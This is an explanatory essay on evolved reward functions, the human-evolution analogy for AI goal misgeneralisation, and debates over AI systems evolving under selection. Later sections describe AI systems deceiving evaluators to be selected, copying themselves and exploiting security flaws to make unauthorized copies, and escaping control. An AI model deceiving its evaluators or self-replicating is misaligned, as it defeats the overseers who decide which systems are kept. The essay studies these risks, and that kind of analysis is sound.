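A second type of agent predicted the reward from each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. In count-flip and mod-inc, with 100 interactions, its evolved rewards were almost uncorrelated with fitness. Yet in count-flip it reached an average fitness of 0.70, better than the learners in the table, because it had inherited predictions that already led to good actions. This resembles shielding. In a related experiment, Batali and Grundy gave agents random starting weights at birth, so that only the reward network could pass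 anything useful to the next generation. The predicting agents did much worse, but their rewards matched fitness more closely. In the agents that chose actions directly, the match stayed about the same. Inherited skill can therefore weaken selection for an accurate goal, though it didn't do so in both designs.

### Rewards for moving, for danger and for nothing

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, also selected agents through survival and reproduction. Their agents need energy to live longer and have more children, and they inherit how rewarding they find food and movement. Starting from random values, most populations evolved a positive reward for food, as one would expect. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which is consistent with movement using energy, and strongly positive in others.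 A strongly positive reward can make agents too active to forage efficiently.

Their 2025 study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, adds predators and lets prey evolve a reward or penalty for seeing them. A fear-like penalty evolved, but only after the prey had evolved a reward for seeing their own kind. When the threat stayed in one place, the prey instead evolved a reward for it, because other prey avoided the area and uneaten food built up there. The reward was a proxy for food, but an observer who knew only that these agents liked being near something dangerous would probably conclude that selection had failed.

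Other experiments select on success in a game. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play capture the flag. Selection depended on winning, but each agent learned from its own internal reward, which gave different weights to events such as picking up a flag and so provided feedback long before a match ended. Population-based training evolved these weights.

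Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched a space of only eight reward functions for agents playing Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each function gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1 at each moment, depending only on whether the ball is behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own paddle. After every million steps of training, the researchers tested the agents, dropped the worst reward function for each of three aims, and added new ones until they had tried all eight.

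| What the researchers selected for | Where the ball earned a reward in the winning version |
|---|---|
| Winning points | Behind the opponent's paddle |
| Losing points | Nowhere |
| Long rallies | Between the paddles or behind the opponent's paddle |

When selection favoured losing points, the winning reward function gave the agent no reward at all. An agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point anyway, and several other reward functions did about as well, so this one may have won by chance. Selecting for a behaviour can therefore favour an agent with no goal.

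The result for long rallies is more surprising. The winning version rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles, as one might expect, but also for getting the ball past the opponent, which ends the rally. This reward may be easier to learn from because it stops only when the agent itself misses, which is what the agent controls most directly. However, the search had eight candidates, and agents did not inherit what earlier ones had learned, so it was closer to a knockout tournament than to open-ended evolution.

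In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector allowed a much larger range of rewards. They used genetic programming to evolve whole programs that calculate a reward, and selected the programs by how well agents learned with them. Muszyński and colleagues describe this as a replacement for the exhaustive search in the boxes experiment, which becomes impractical as the number of possible rewards grows. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya took a more conservative approach in their robot studies. They evolved shaping rewards, which leave the best behaviour unchanged, so evolving a reward doesn't always change what the agent is ultimately trying to do.

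A hand-written proxy reward can leave out something that selection would favour. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) gave simulated agents a reward based on energy, and the agents lost interest in mating until the researchers rewarded mating as well. If the agents had inherited their rewards, those that lost interest would have left few offspring, and selection would have favoured any mutation that made mating rewarding.

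### What if the reward is genetic success?

Some researchers avoid evolved proxies by rewarding agents directly for the success of their genes. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that evolution aligns rewards with fitness only slowly, and that the rewards that best serve fitness keep changing. When many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so a reward that suited one generation may suit the next less well, and evolved rewards may never settle.

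Their method fixes the reward in advance. It rewards an agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in its relatives. In two simple worlds, this produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The comparison mainly shows the value of learning from every event in an agent's life, which ordinary evolutionary algorithms don't do. It doesn't show that genetic success is a better reward than a good proxy, because the other agents weren't learning from evolved proxies.

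*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) shows how agents' behaviour towards relatives changes when their reward depends on shared genes. Each agent in the simulation has a short string of genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff multiplied by *h*, the share of genes the two have in common.

The agents play a game in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. A purely selfish agent never cooperates. With the genetic reward, cooperating adds *hb* and subtracts *c*, where *h* is the fraction of genes the two agents share, so an agent gains by cooperating whenever *hb* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, an agent with six genes should cooperate with anyone who shares at least four of them. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use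 to explain why animals help their kin. In a population of 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-variant genes, the agents learned to cooperate about as the rule predicts. With selfish rewards, none of them cooperated.

The agreement follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the reward, and the genes didn't evolve. The experiment therefore shows what agents that valued genetic success would do, but not that selection would produce such agents.

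Both methods also depend on someone outside the simulation who can identify genes and count copies. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward comes from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation. Animals have no such help, so they would still need proxies.

### What happens when the world changes?

A change in the world can make an agent's skills outdated, its goal outdated, or both. If a forager's usual path to food is blocked, it can keep its goal and only needs to learn a new path. If its usual food becomes poisonous, it needs a different goal, because better navigation would bring it to the poison sooner.

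Some evidence suggests that a learned reward can still work after changes of the first sort. Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used gradients rather than evolution to search for reward functions that increased what an agent earned on its task over its whole lifetime. The resulting rewards encouraged useful exploration, and they still worked for other kinds of learner and when the effects of actions changed. A policy specifies what to do rather than what to aim for, and it transfers less easily than a reward.

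This result also helps separate the effect of evolution from the effect of having two loops. Gradients in the outer loop produced rewards that differed from the task's own reward, just as selection does. This difference therefore doesn't depend on mutation or populations, and can arise whenever an outer process sets goals for a learner with limited time and knowledge.

Agents do better when they can revise a goal that has become outdated. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) tested a method that updates agents' rewards as they learn and form expectations. In a simple ecosystem where survival came to require very different behaviour, the population abandoned a behaviour it had initially found rewarding. But the method was built to update rewards, so its success provides little evidence about agents whose inherited goals stay fixed for life.

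The experiments described here provide little direct evidence of how much fitness agents lose when a fixed, evolved goal becomes outdated. Batali and Grundy's small-world would be a good place to measure this loss, because its design keeps the value of each state separate from the effect of each action. Good states are four places apart and an agent moves at most three, so it can't land on two good states in a row. At best, it lands on one every other step, for an average of half a point per step.

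Researchers could evolve a population there, freeze its genes, and then swap the values of the good and bad states. An agent that had played perfectly would then lose half a point per step if it kept behaving the same way, although it could still gain half a point per step by behaving differently. More practice wouldn't help, because its inherited reward would still favour the old states. In a separate test, researchers could keep the original values and change how far each action moves the agent. Its score should then fall at first and recover as it learns. The evolved rewards were imperfect even in the original world, so the contrast between the two tests would probably be less clear in real agents.

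The experiment would also need learners that receive fitness itself as their reward. Suppose the evolved agents score 0.1 after plenty of practice in the changed world and these learners score 0.4. The difference of 0.3 would be a reasonable estimate of how much the outdated goal lowers the evolved agents' score. Turning selection back on would show how many generations the population needs to evolve a better goal. Running the experiment with and without inherited instincts would test whether shielding leaves a population with worse goals than its earlier behaviour suggested.

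### The goal was given a place in advance

In nearly all of these studies, the experimenters designed every agent with a component that specifies its goal. Ackley and Littman connected the evaluation network to the learning rule, and Batali and Grundy did the same with their reward network. The Pong agents had a learning algorithm that maximizes whatever reward it receives. Evolution could change what the agents valued, but they would have tried to increase some number whatever their genes. So the simulations are good evidence that evolved goals can differ from fitness, but much weaker evidence that selection would create an internal objective in a system that began without one.

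Batali and Grundy give a reason to expect that evolving a useful learner also means evolving some kind of innate evaluation. An animal that learns to behave better needs a standard for judging which changes are improvements. If it also learned that standard, it would have needed another one to guide that learning, and so on. At some point there must be a standard that it didn't learn.

Batali and Grundy point out that in real animals the evaluation is spread across the nervous system, the senses and the chemistry of the body. The argument doesn't imply that it will be a single number in an identifiable place. Najarro and Risi's robots are a further difficulty because they adapted to a new injury without any reward signal. Any standard in their learning rules may be only a tendency to settle into a working gait.

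Some work has given evolution more freedom over the goal. Batali and Grundy describe experiments from 1993 in which Nolfi and Parisi's agents evolved their own teaching signals, produced by the same network that controlled their behaviour. The signals helped the agents learn but were hard to predict. Even here, the researchers had decided in advance that certain outputs would act as a teacher.

A possible exception is Pontes and colleagues' study of how associative learning evolves in digital organisms. The organisms evolved reflexes when patterns in their environment stayed the same across generations, and evolved learning, which built on those reflexes, when the patterns changed between generations but held steady within a lifetime. An "intrinsic value system" evolved alongside the behaviour and reinforced what the organisms learned. The more of the machinery for reinforcement the organisms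 had at the start, the weaker this is as an example of a goal arising unprompted.

A clearer experiment would start with organisms that can store and compare information but have no reward input and no built-in learning rule. If learners evolved, researchers could alter any part that rates outcomes and see whether the organism learns to seek something else, as proposed for the forager in the first section.

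## What does the human case show about evolved goals?

In the simulations, experimenters gave nearly every agent a component for its goal. Nobody did this for human beings, so they are the main example of selection producing both a capable planner and the things it wants. Discussions of this case usually compare what people want with inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. The argument has five steps:

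1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. It eventually produced human brains, which can plan.
3. Those brains want food, sex, status and children, but hardly any of them want to spread genes.
4. Contraception and artificial sweeteners let people have sex without offspring and sweetness without calories, and people use both.
5. A search that selects for one objective can therefore produce a capable optimizer that pursues others.

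The conclusion is only that this can happen. Anyone who predicts that it will happen in AI needs further evidence.

### From taste buds to AI

Biologists often used to model animals as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. Few of them meant it literally, according to a reader's comment on Soares's *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022). In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this model with one in which animals have many specialized adaptations, each dealing with something that usually went along with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. They called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

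Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" among people who worry about AI. In his essay of that title, he describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to circuitry that makes an animal want more of what it has just eaten. When sugar and fat were scarce, this led people to the food they most needed. Now that the available food has changed, the same taste bud can lead them to eat too much chocolate, gain weight, find fewer partners and have fewer children. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, so our ancestors couldn't have aimed at it.

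Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to AI in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes eat because they are hungry, and can't work out how a meal affects the spread of their genes. Humans can work this out, but still eat because they are hungry or enjoy the food. Soares expects AI to follow the same pattern in what he calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes capable far outside the situations it trained in, but its good behaviour in training does not carry over.

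He expects this because the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not unintended goals. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are goes hungry, and the method that fixes this mistake also works on other problems. A couple who use contraception get what they want and may have no mistaken beliefs, so nothing in their experience pushes them towards wanting to spread their genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

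Soares separates two claims that are often confused. The weaker claim is that people don't maximize their genetic fitness, which facts about humans can support directly. The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be very good. That claim also needs a reason to think that small mismatches become large ones. Soares's reason is that two similar goals tend to lead to very different outcomes once an agent is powerful enough to pursue either to an extreme.

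### Do people try to spread their genes?

Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects most readers to feel the same. This thought experiment only tests people's intuitions, so their actual behavior is better evidence.

Most countries are now well below the replacement rate of about 2.1 births per woman, as Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, his review of this debate. The replacement rate is slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. If a country stayed at 1.4 births per woman, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the one before, and the great-grandchildren's generation would be about 30% of the original size.

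A smaller family can sometimes leave more descendants, so low birth rates alone don't prove that people aren't maximizing fitness. Parents who have six children, of whom a quarter survive, leave 1.5 adults on average, while parents who have three, of whom two thirds survive, leave two. This argument is weak in rich countries, where nearly all children survive. Parents there who have one child instead of two will have fewer grandchildren unless that child has at least twice as many children as each of the two would have had.

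Birth rates also reflect the cost of raising children, which could limit even someone who cared only about genes. Sperm donation removes most of that cost, because other people raise the child. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. If people cared mainly about spreading their genes, men would pay large sums to donate. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but didn't try.

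Many people strongly want children, and this is probably the human desire closest to genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that prevents disease by replacing all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, even though it would end the spread of their genes. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but adoptive parents already love children who carry none of their genes beyond those that people share anyway. Wanting a child is therefore still a proxy for spreading genes.

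### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, whom Byrnes discusses, objects to the claim that evolution was selecting for fitness. He argues that evolution selects traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets every pale moth reproduce but only half of the dark ones. Pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark moths. This ratio measures how strongly the breeder favours paleness, but it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness. In nature the favoured trait also changes. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones spread again when the air became cleaner.

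On this view, we should compare people's desires with the traits that selection favoured, and they match much better. Selection favoured caring for one's children, and most parents still do. Some foragers have long limited family size through infanticide or neglect, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People also had to want to keep their children alive, and they weighed that against other things they wanted. Sotala concludes that people have mostly kept the goals they evolved, which he sees as weak evidence that an AI's goals would last too.

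Sotala is right that nature has no coded fitness function, only effective selection pressure. But the argument from human evolution doesn't depend on nature having had a target. A liking for sugar spread because it led people to calories, and people kept it when extra calories stopped helping. To say that people still have their old desires is to say that they execute adaptations. The two colours of moth also spread for related reasons, since birds had trouble seeing the moths in both cases.

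Sotala's objection weakens predictions about how large the gap will be in an artificial system. The traits that helped people's genes spread varied with the climate, the food supply and the behaviour of other people. Engineers can keep the same fitness function throughout a search, and can choose one that a candidate can represent. This gives the search a steadier target than human evolution had, though it wouldn't separate a forager that wants food from one that wants red things if all the food is red.

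### Are humans an evolutionary success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell accepts that people don't consciously maximize fitness but denies that this is a failure. He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans score over 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. He argues that a real failure would have been a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out. We have found no ruins from earlier species that did this.

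The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we would also expect to find none if no earlier species became that intelligent. The population figure is much harder to dismiss, because it shows that a species can have goals that differ from fitness and still do extremely well for a long time.

Readers of Cannell's essay replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of a population, even if the population shrinks. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose that when the gene is rare, each carrier has 1.1 surviving offspring and each non-carrier has 1. Both numbers fall as the gene spreads, and are 0.3 lower once everyone has it. Carriers always have 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene takes over. By then each individual has 0.8 offspring, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation.

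Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, so a gene that is too harmful can disappear along with the population that carries it. His critics think selection between groups is much weaker than selection within them. If they are right, a large population is a poor measure of whether people do what selection favoured.

His argument also changes what counts as success. People who build an AI usually want more from it than survival, and a system could make billions of copies of itself while doing nothing they wanted. Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024) calls humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection in a broad sense. One reader thought this supported the view that AI will become very good at surviving, but not that it will do what people trained it to do.

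Natural selection may slowly narrow the gap, because people who strongly want children leave more descendants. Suppose a heritable desire for children starts in 1% of people and gives them 20% more descendants per generation. The desire would take about 25 generations, or more than 600 years, to spread to half the population. Technology and culture can repeatedly change what the desire leads to in that time. In an artificial system, as with the foragers, this correction ends when the search stops.

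### Does gradient training avoid the problem?

Quintin Pope, another writer in Byrnes's review, objects that human evolution worked very differently from the training of modern AI. Genes build a brain that learns, along with reward signals such as sweetness and pain that guide the learning. They don't specify most of an adult's behaviour, so each child has to learn almost everything anew. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

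A child who grows up in a city learns from different experiences and becomes a different adult from one who grew up on the savannah. Pope compares this to training two models by the same method on different data. Differences between the two models don't show how either one would behave in a new setting, so Pope concludes that a modern person isn't an example of a trained system that went wrong when its surroundings changed.

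This is a good reason not to treat humans as a direct test of ordinary AI training. But the innate rewards carried over from one environment to the other, and their connection with fitness weakened. The human case is therefore closer to the simulated agents that opened food boxes, which also inherited a reward and had to learn how to obtain it.

There is also a second gap, between people's innate rewards and what they want as adults. Byrnes points out that cocaine would strongly activate his brain's reward system, but he doesn't want to take any. Even if an evolutionary search found rewards that matched its fitness function perfectly, someone would still have to check what the learner came to want.

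Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two learning updates per second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes only one update to the gene pool. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Culture let humans pass some of it on. If culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. AI developers already keep what their models learn during training, so he sees no comparable body of lost learning that they could suddenly begin to preserve.

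Byrnes thinks this explanation is incomplete. Human progress depends on passing on ideas, but also on judging which ones make sense and building on them. An AI that could do all of this could invent new technologies and so create situations that nobody had tested it in. His point doesn't depend on Pope's bottleneck, because these situations come from what the AI can do, however it learned to do it.

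Another critic replied to Pope that evolution would have produced proxies even if it had selected behaviour directly, because many rules fit the same experience. Pope answered that the rule a search finds depends on how its parameters produce behaviour, and that a genome does this very differently from the weights of a neural network.

The critic's view is partly supported by the evolved networks that ate correctly only while food and poison alternated. But their rule was a reflex, so the example shows that direct selection can produce behaviour that fails in other conditions, not that it produces a planner with the wrong goal.

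Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ but don't find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, they argue that natural selection favored compact solutions because the human genome is small. Our ancestors benefited from appearing to be good friends, and genes that made them genuine friends were a simple way to achieve that. A model trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could talk like a friend in each familiar situation without caring about anyone.

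Removing the genetic bottleneck could therefore make a system's goals better or worse. Engineers can correct far more of the system's behaviour, but the system also has more room to store behaviour that merely looks right. We can't tell from the human case which effect is larger, because humans evolved only with the narrow bottleneck.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the 2025 book, compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose which behaviours to breed for and control much of the dogs' environment, as AI developers do when they choose training data and tasks. Over about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs developed smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people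 unprovoked.

The essay argues that judging dogs by whether they maximize genetic fitness is misleading, because breeders selected them to behave well in the homes and jobs that people gave them. By that standard, breeding worked well. Gradient descent has further advantages over breeding because it adjusts every weight instead of relying on lucky mutations, and because a language model can represent ideas, such as human welfare, that a dog's genome can't encode. The essay accepts that a model can understand its developers' goals without sharing them.

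Dogs have never had the power to replace their owners, so their good behaviour doesn't show what they would do with it. The essay imagines superintelligent dogs that create ideal owners, who play with them more and love them more deeply than people could, and real people might then be in the way. Breeders could avoid this by raising intelligence slowly and checking the dogs' goals at each step, which natural selection never did with humans.

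Breeding is an even better comparison for evolutionary search than for gradient descent, because breeding and evolutionary search both work by selecting which candidates reproduce. When mathematicians run AlphaEvolve for a short time, look for exploits and fix the evaluator, they act like breeders. If they left it running for months and used whatever came out, the search would be more like natural selection, although it would still have a coded fitness function.

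### Which systems are most like humans?

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who wants humans to spread their genes. Ev writes a learning algorithm for their brains and gives them innate rewards, such as pleasure from sweet food. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking hormones to avoid pregnancy. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take drugs to reduce it.

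The gap doesn't require evolution, as the rewards that Zheng and colleagues found with gradients already showed. In Ev's story it also arises when a designer writes the rewards by hand, because the learners then have a long time to learn and enough power to change their surroundings. Evolutionary search can add to the problem because people may not know what rewards it has created.

| System | What the outer process sets | What happens between corrections | Similarity to the human case |
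|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved learner that works alone for years | Learning rules and rewards | It learns a great deal and can change its surroundings | High |
| Byrnes's Ev and her humans | Learning rules and rewards, chosen by a designer | They learn and build for 100,000 years | High, although nothing evolved |
| Agents that open food boxes | Rewards | They learn for 10,000 steps in a fixed world | Similar structure, but far simpler |
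| Dogs | Genes | They learn during their lives while owners watch | Moderate |
| Coding agents evolved around a frozen language model | Code and instructions | They do tasks, but the model's weights don't change | Low |
| Ordinary gradient training | The weights that produce behaviour | The model handles one batch of examples | Low |

The comparison could become more relevant if AI developers rely more on meta-learning, in which one process designs or trains another learner. A comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggests that evolution might then be a better guide than human learning. Byrnes doubts that an outer loop will do most of the design, but his worry about long unsupervised learning also applies to hand-designed systems.

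One important difference is that Ev ignored her humans for 100,000 years, while real engineers can inspect a system, correct it and stop it. People can also judge results they couldn't produce themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still tell an AI not to make one. Byrnes describes this as part of the case that good behaviour may generalise better than abilities do. He remains doubtful, because an AI that keeps learning will encounter choices its supervisors haven't considered. How far the human example applies therefore depends partly on how much a system does between checks, even if its training never changes.

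### How much can one case prove?

The human case is a counterexample to the claim that a search for one objective must produce an optimizer that pursues that objective, but a single case doesn't establish how often the two differ. If we began by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, observing this one case would leave a 95% range from about 16% to 99%. Even that range assumes that human evolution was a random draw from systems like the ones we want to predict, which it wasn't.

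Other animals also inherit desires that usually lead to fitness without being desires for fitness, but none has human-level general intelligence. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist calls human evolution our only example of an outer loop producing a general intelligence. So we have plenty of evidence that selection produces such proxies for fitness, but only one case that shows what happens to them in a species that can transform the world.

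The human case also can't show how selection affects agents that understand the fitness function, because people have understood genes for only a few generations. A language model could understand a description of its own evaluator while selection is still shaping the model.

Nobody checked the results of human evolution against an intended objective. A designer who wanted people to spread their genes could have given early humans contraceptives, seen them have sex without having children, and changed their rewards before letting them populate the world. Because nobody ran such a test, the human case can't show that careful testing would fail. It does suggest that anyone who evolves a learner should test it by giving it an easy way to get what it seems to want without achieving the designer's goal, and enough time to learn to use it.

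## What happens to goals when AI systems are themselves copied, varied and selected?

In all the searches described so far, people started a program that scored candidates and chose parents. Selection can also act on whole AI systems without such a program. A company trains several versions of a model, releases the one that does best in its tests, and builds the next version from it. Hobbyists download an open model, fine-tune it or merge it with another, and share the result, which others copy and change again. AI systems that help design their successors can also pass traits on to them. No single fitness function covers all of this. The selection pressure comes from anyone, or anything, whose choices affect which systems leave descendants.

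AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for evolution if they vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of descendants because of those traits. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between developers already amounts to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay written in reply, accepts that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs but points out that dog breeding and the spread of a virus also meet Lewontin's conditions. Meeting them therefore reveals little about which traits will become common, because that depends on who or what controls reproduction.

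### Breeding and uncontrolled spread

In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as in an ordinary evolutionary search. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone choosing the criteria. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had rewarded either.

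They warn that AI capable of evolving in this way may appear soon, and that it could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. AI systems also use resources that people need, so an efficient self-replicator could do great harm just by multiplying. AI could evolve much faster than animals, because it can inherit what its predecessors learned and improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

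Imperfect attempts at control could make the problem worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only half of those with a trick for hiding, and both kinds copy themselves equally fast between clean-ups. If one program in 10,000 has the trick at the start, about 20% of programs have it after two clean-ups and over 90% after three.

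Müller and his co-authors think that even breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals was. Farmers bred cows for milk and dogs for their coats, traits that had no effect on whether people could control the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could also make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. The paper's main recommendation is that humans keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

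### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in PNAS in July 2026 that today's AI is domesticated, not feral. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the argument at greater length. Müller and his co-authors had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents become parents, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

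The April paper had also argued that open models have so many users selecting for different things that the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of independent breeders who produced dogs and medieval crops. He thinks the users' differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards the same selfish type. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' purposes, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

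He also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape. His example is chess programs, which have improved for decades and now play far better than any human, but are no harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves. Getting better at chess doesn't help it mislead its owners or copy itself to another computer, whereas getting better at programming could help a coding agent do both.

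Boudry does expect some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and agrees that it would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would happen about a thousand times in a billion uses. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and by Air and colleagues (2026), in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't produce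 these abilities, but they worry that such abilities would let uncontrolled evolution begin. They think the stakes justify regulation before anyone can prove that the danger is close.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. He objects that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits lost by forgoing a technology, citing opposition to nuclear energy as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about what to prohibit.

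They also disagree about deception. In biology, Boudry says, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes spread if the patterns work. He thinks deception doesn't benefit a deployed language model in this way, because misleading people has no effect on the model's future propagation. That may be true within a single conversation, but deception would affect propagation across a series of models if developers kept the versions that misled them and built on those. Boudry expects developers to do the opposite and train deception out, but they can do this only for deception they notice.

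### A model of AI that designs its successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) works out what follows if deceiving evaluators helps a system reproduce. He starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology, under which the average fitness of a population without mutation rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half the population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Mutation can cancel this rise because most mutations are harmful.

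An AI that writes its own successor may produce one that has little in common with it, so Harris replaces small random mutations with a branching tree of programs. Each program branches to the successors it might write. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will practically never return to an earlier program.

Two things determine which designs become common. Each program fixes the probability that it will propose each successor, and people can't change these probabilities. But people decide how much computing to allocate to each program's descendants, and this allocation is the program's fitness. A successor's amount in the next generation is its parent's amount multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent proposes that successor.

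Suppose one unit of a program has fitness 4 and proposes design X 75% of the time and design Y 25% of the time. The next generation has three units of X and one of Y. If X has fitness 1 and Y has fitness 5, the generation after that has three units descended from X and five from Y, so Y's branch overtakes X's even though the parent proposed X three times as often.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. This is the geometric mean, over a very long time, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 9 has a geometric mean of 3, because it multiplies by 9 every two generations. A lineage with a steady fitness of 4 multiplies by 16 in the same time and takes over, although its ordinary average is lower.

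Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will rise. If every program proposes a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever because there are no alternatives to select. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value the tree can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, which he calls locking.

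Locking matters because it preserves a good design once it has appeared in some lineage. Suppose a new design has fitness 5, everything else has fitness 4, and there is initially one locked copy of the new design for every hundred of the rest. The locked line's size relative to the rest grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation, so it catches up in about 21 generations. A still better design would later overtake it in the same way.

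The fittest systems are not necessarily good for people. If fitness is the sum of a system's real capability and its success at deceiving evaluators, selection favours both. An honest design with a capability of 10 scores 10, while an equally capable design that gains 3 points by deception scores 13. If the tree doesn't contain that second design, selection will favour even a less capable deceptive design, with a score of 8 + 3 = 11, over the honest one.

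The model also allows a disaster if the harm a system can do has no limit. Even if fitness converges to its maximum, a shrinking minority of designs can do more and more damage. For example, if their share of the population halves every generation while the harm each does triples, average harm grows by half every generation.

As a remedy, Harris proposes capping fitness and basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. A system can't win over an automatic test as it might a person, but it can still exploit it, as the AlphaEvolve cases showed. Many things that people want from AI also have no objective test. The theorem assumes that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught most deceivers and cut their computing power, deception would lower fitness and selection would act against it. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and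 its systems can't change how they design successors in response to what people or other systems do.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

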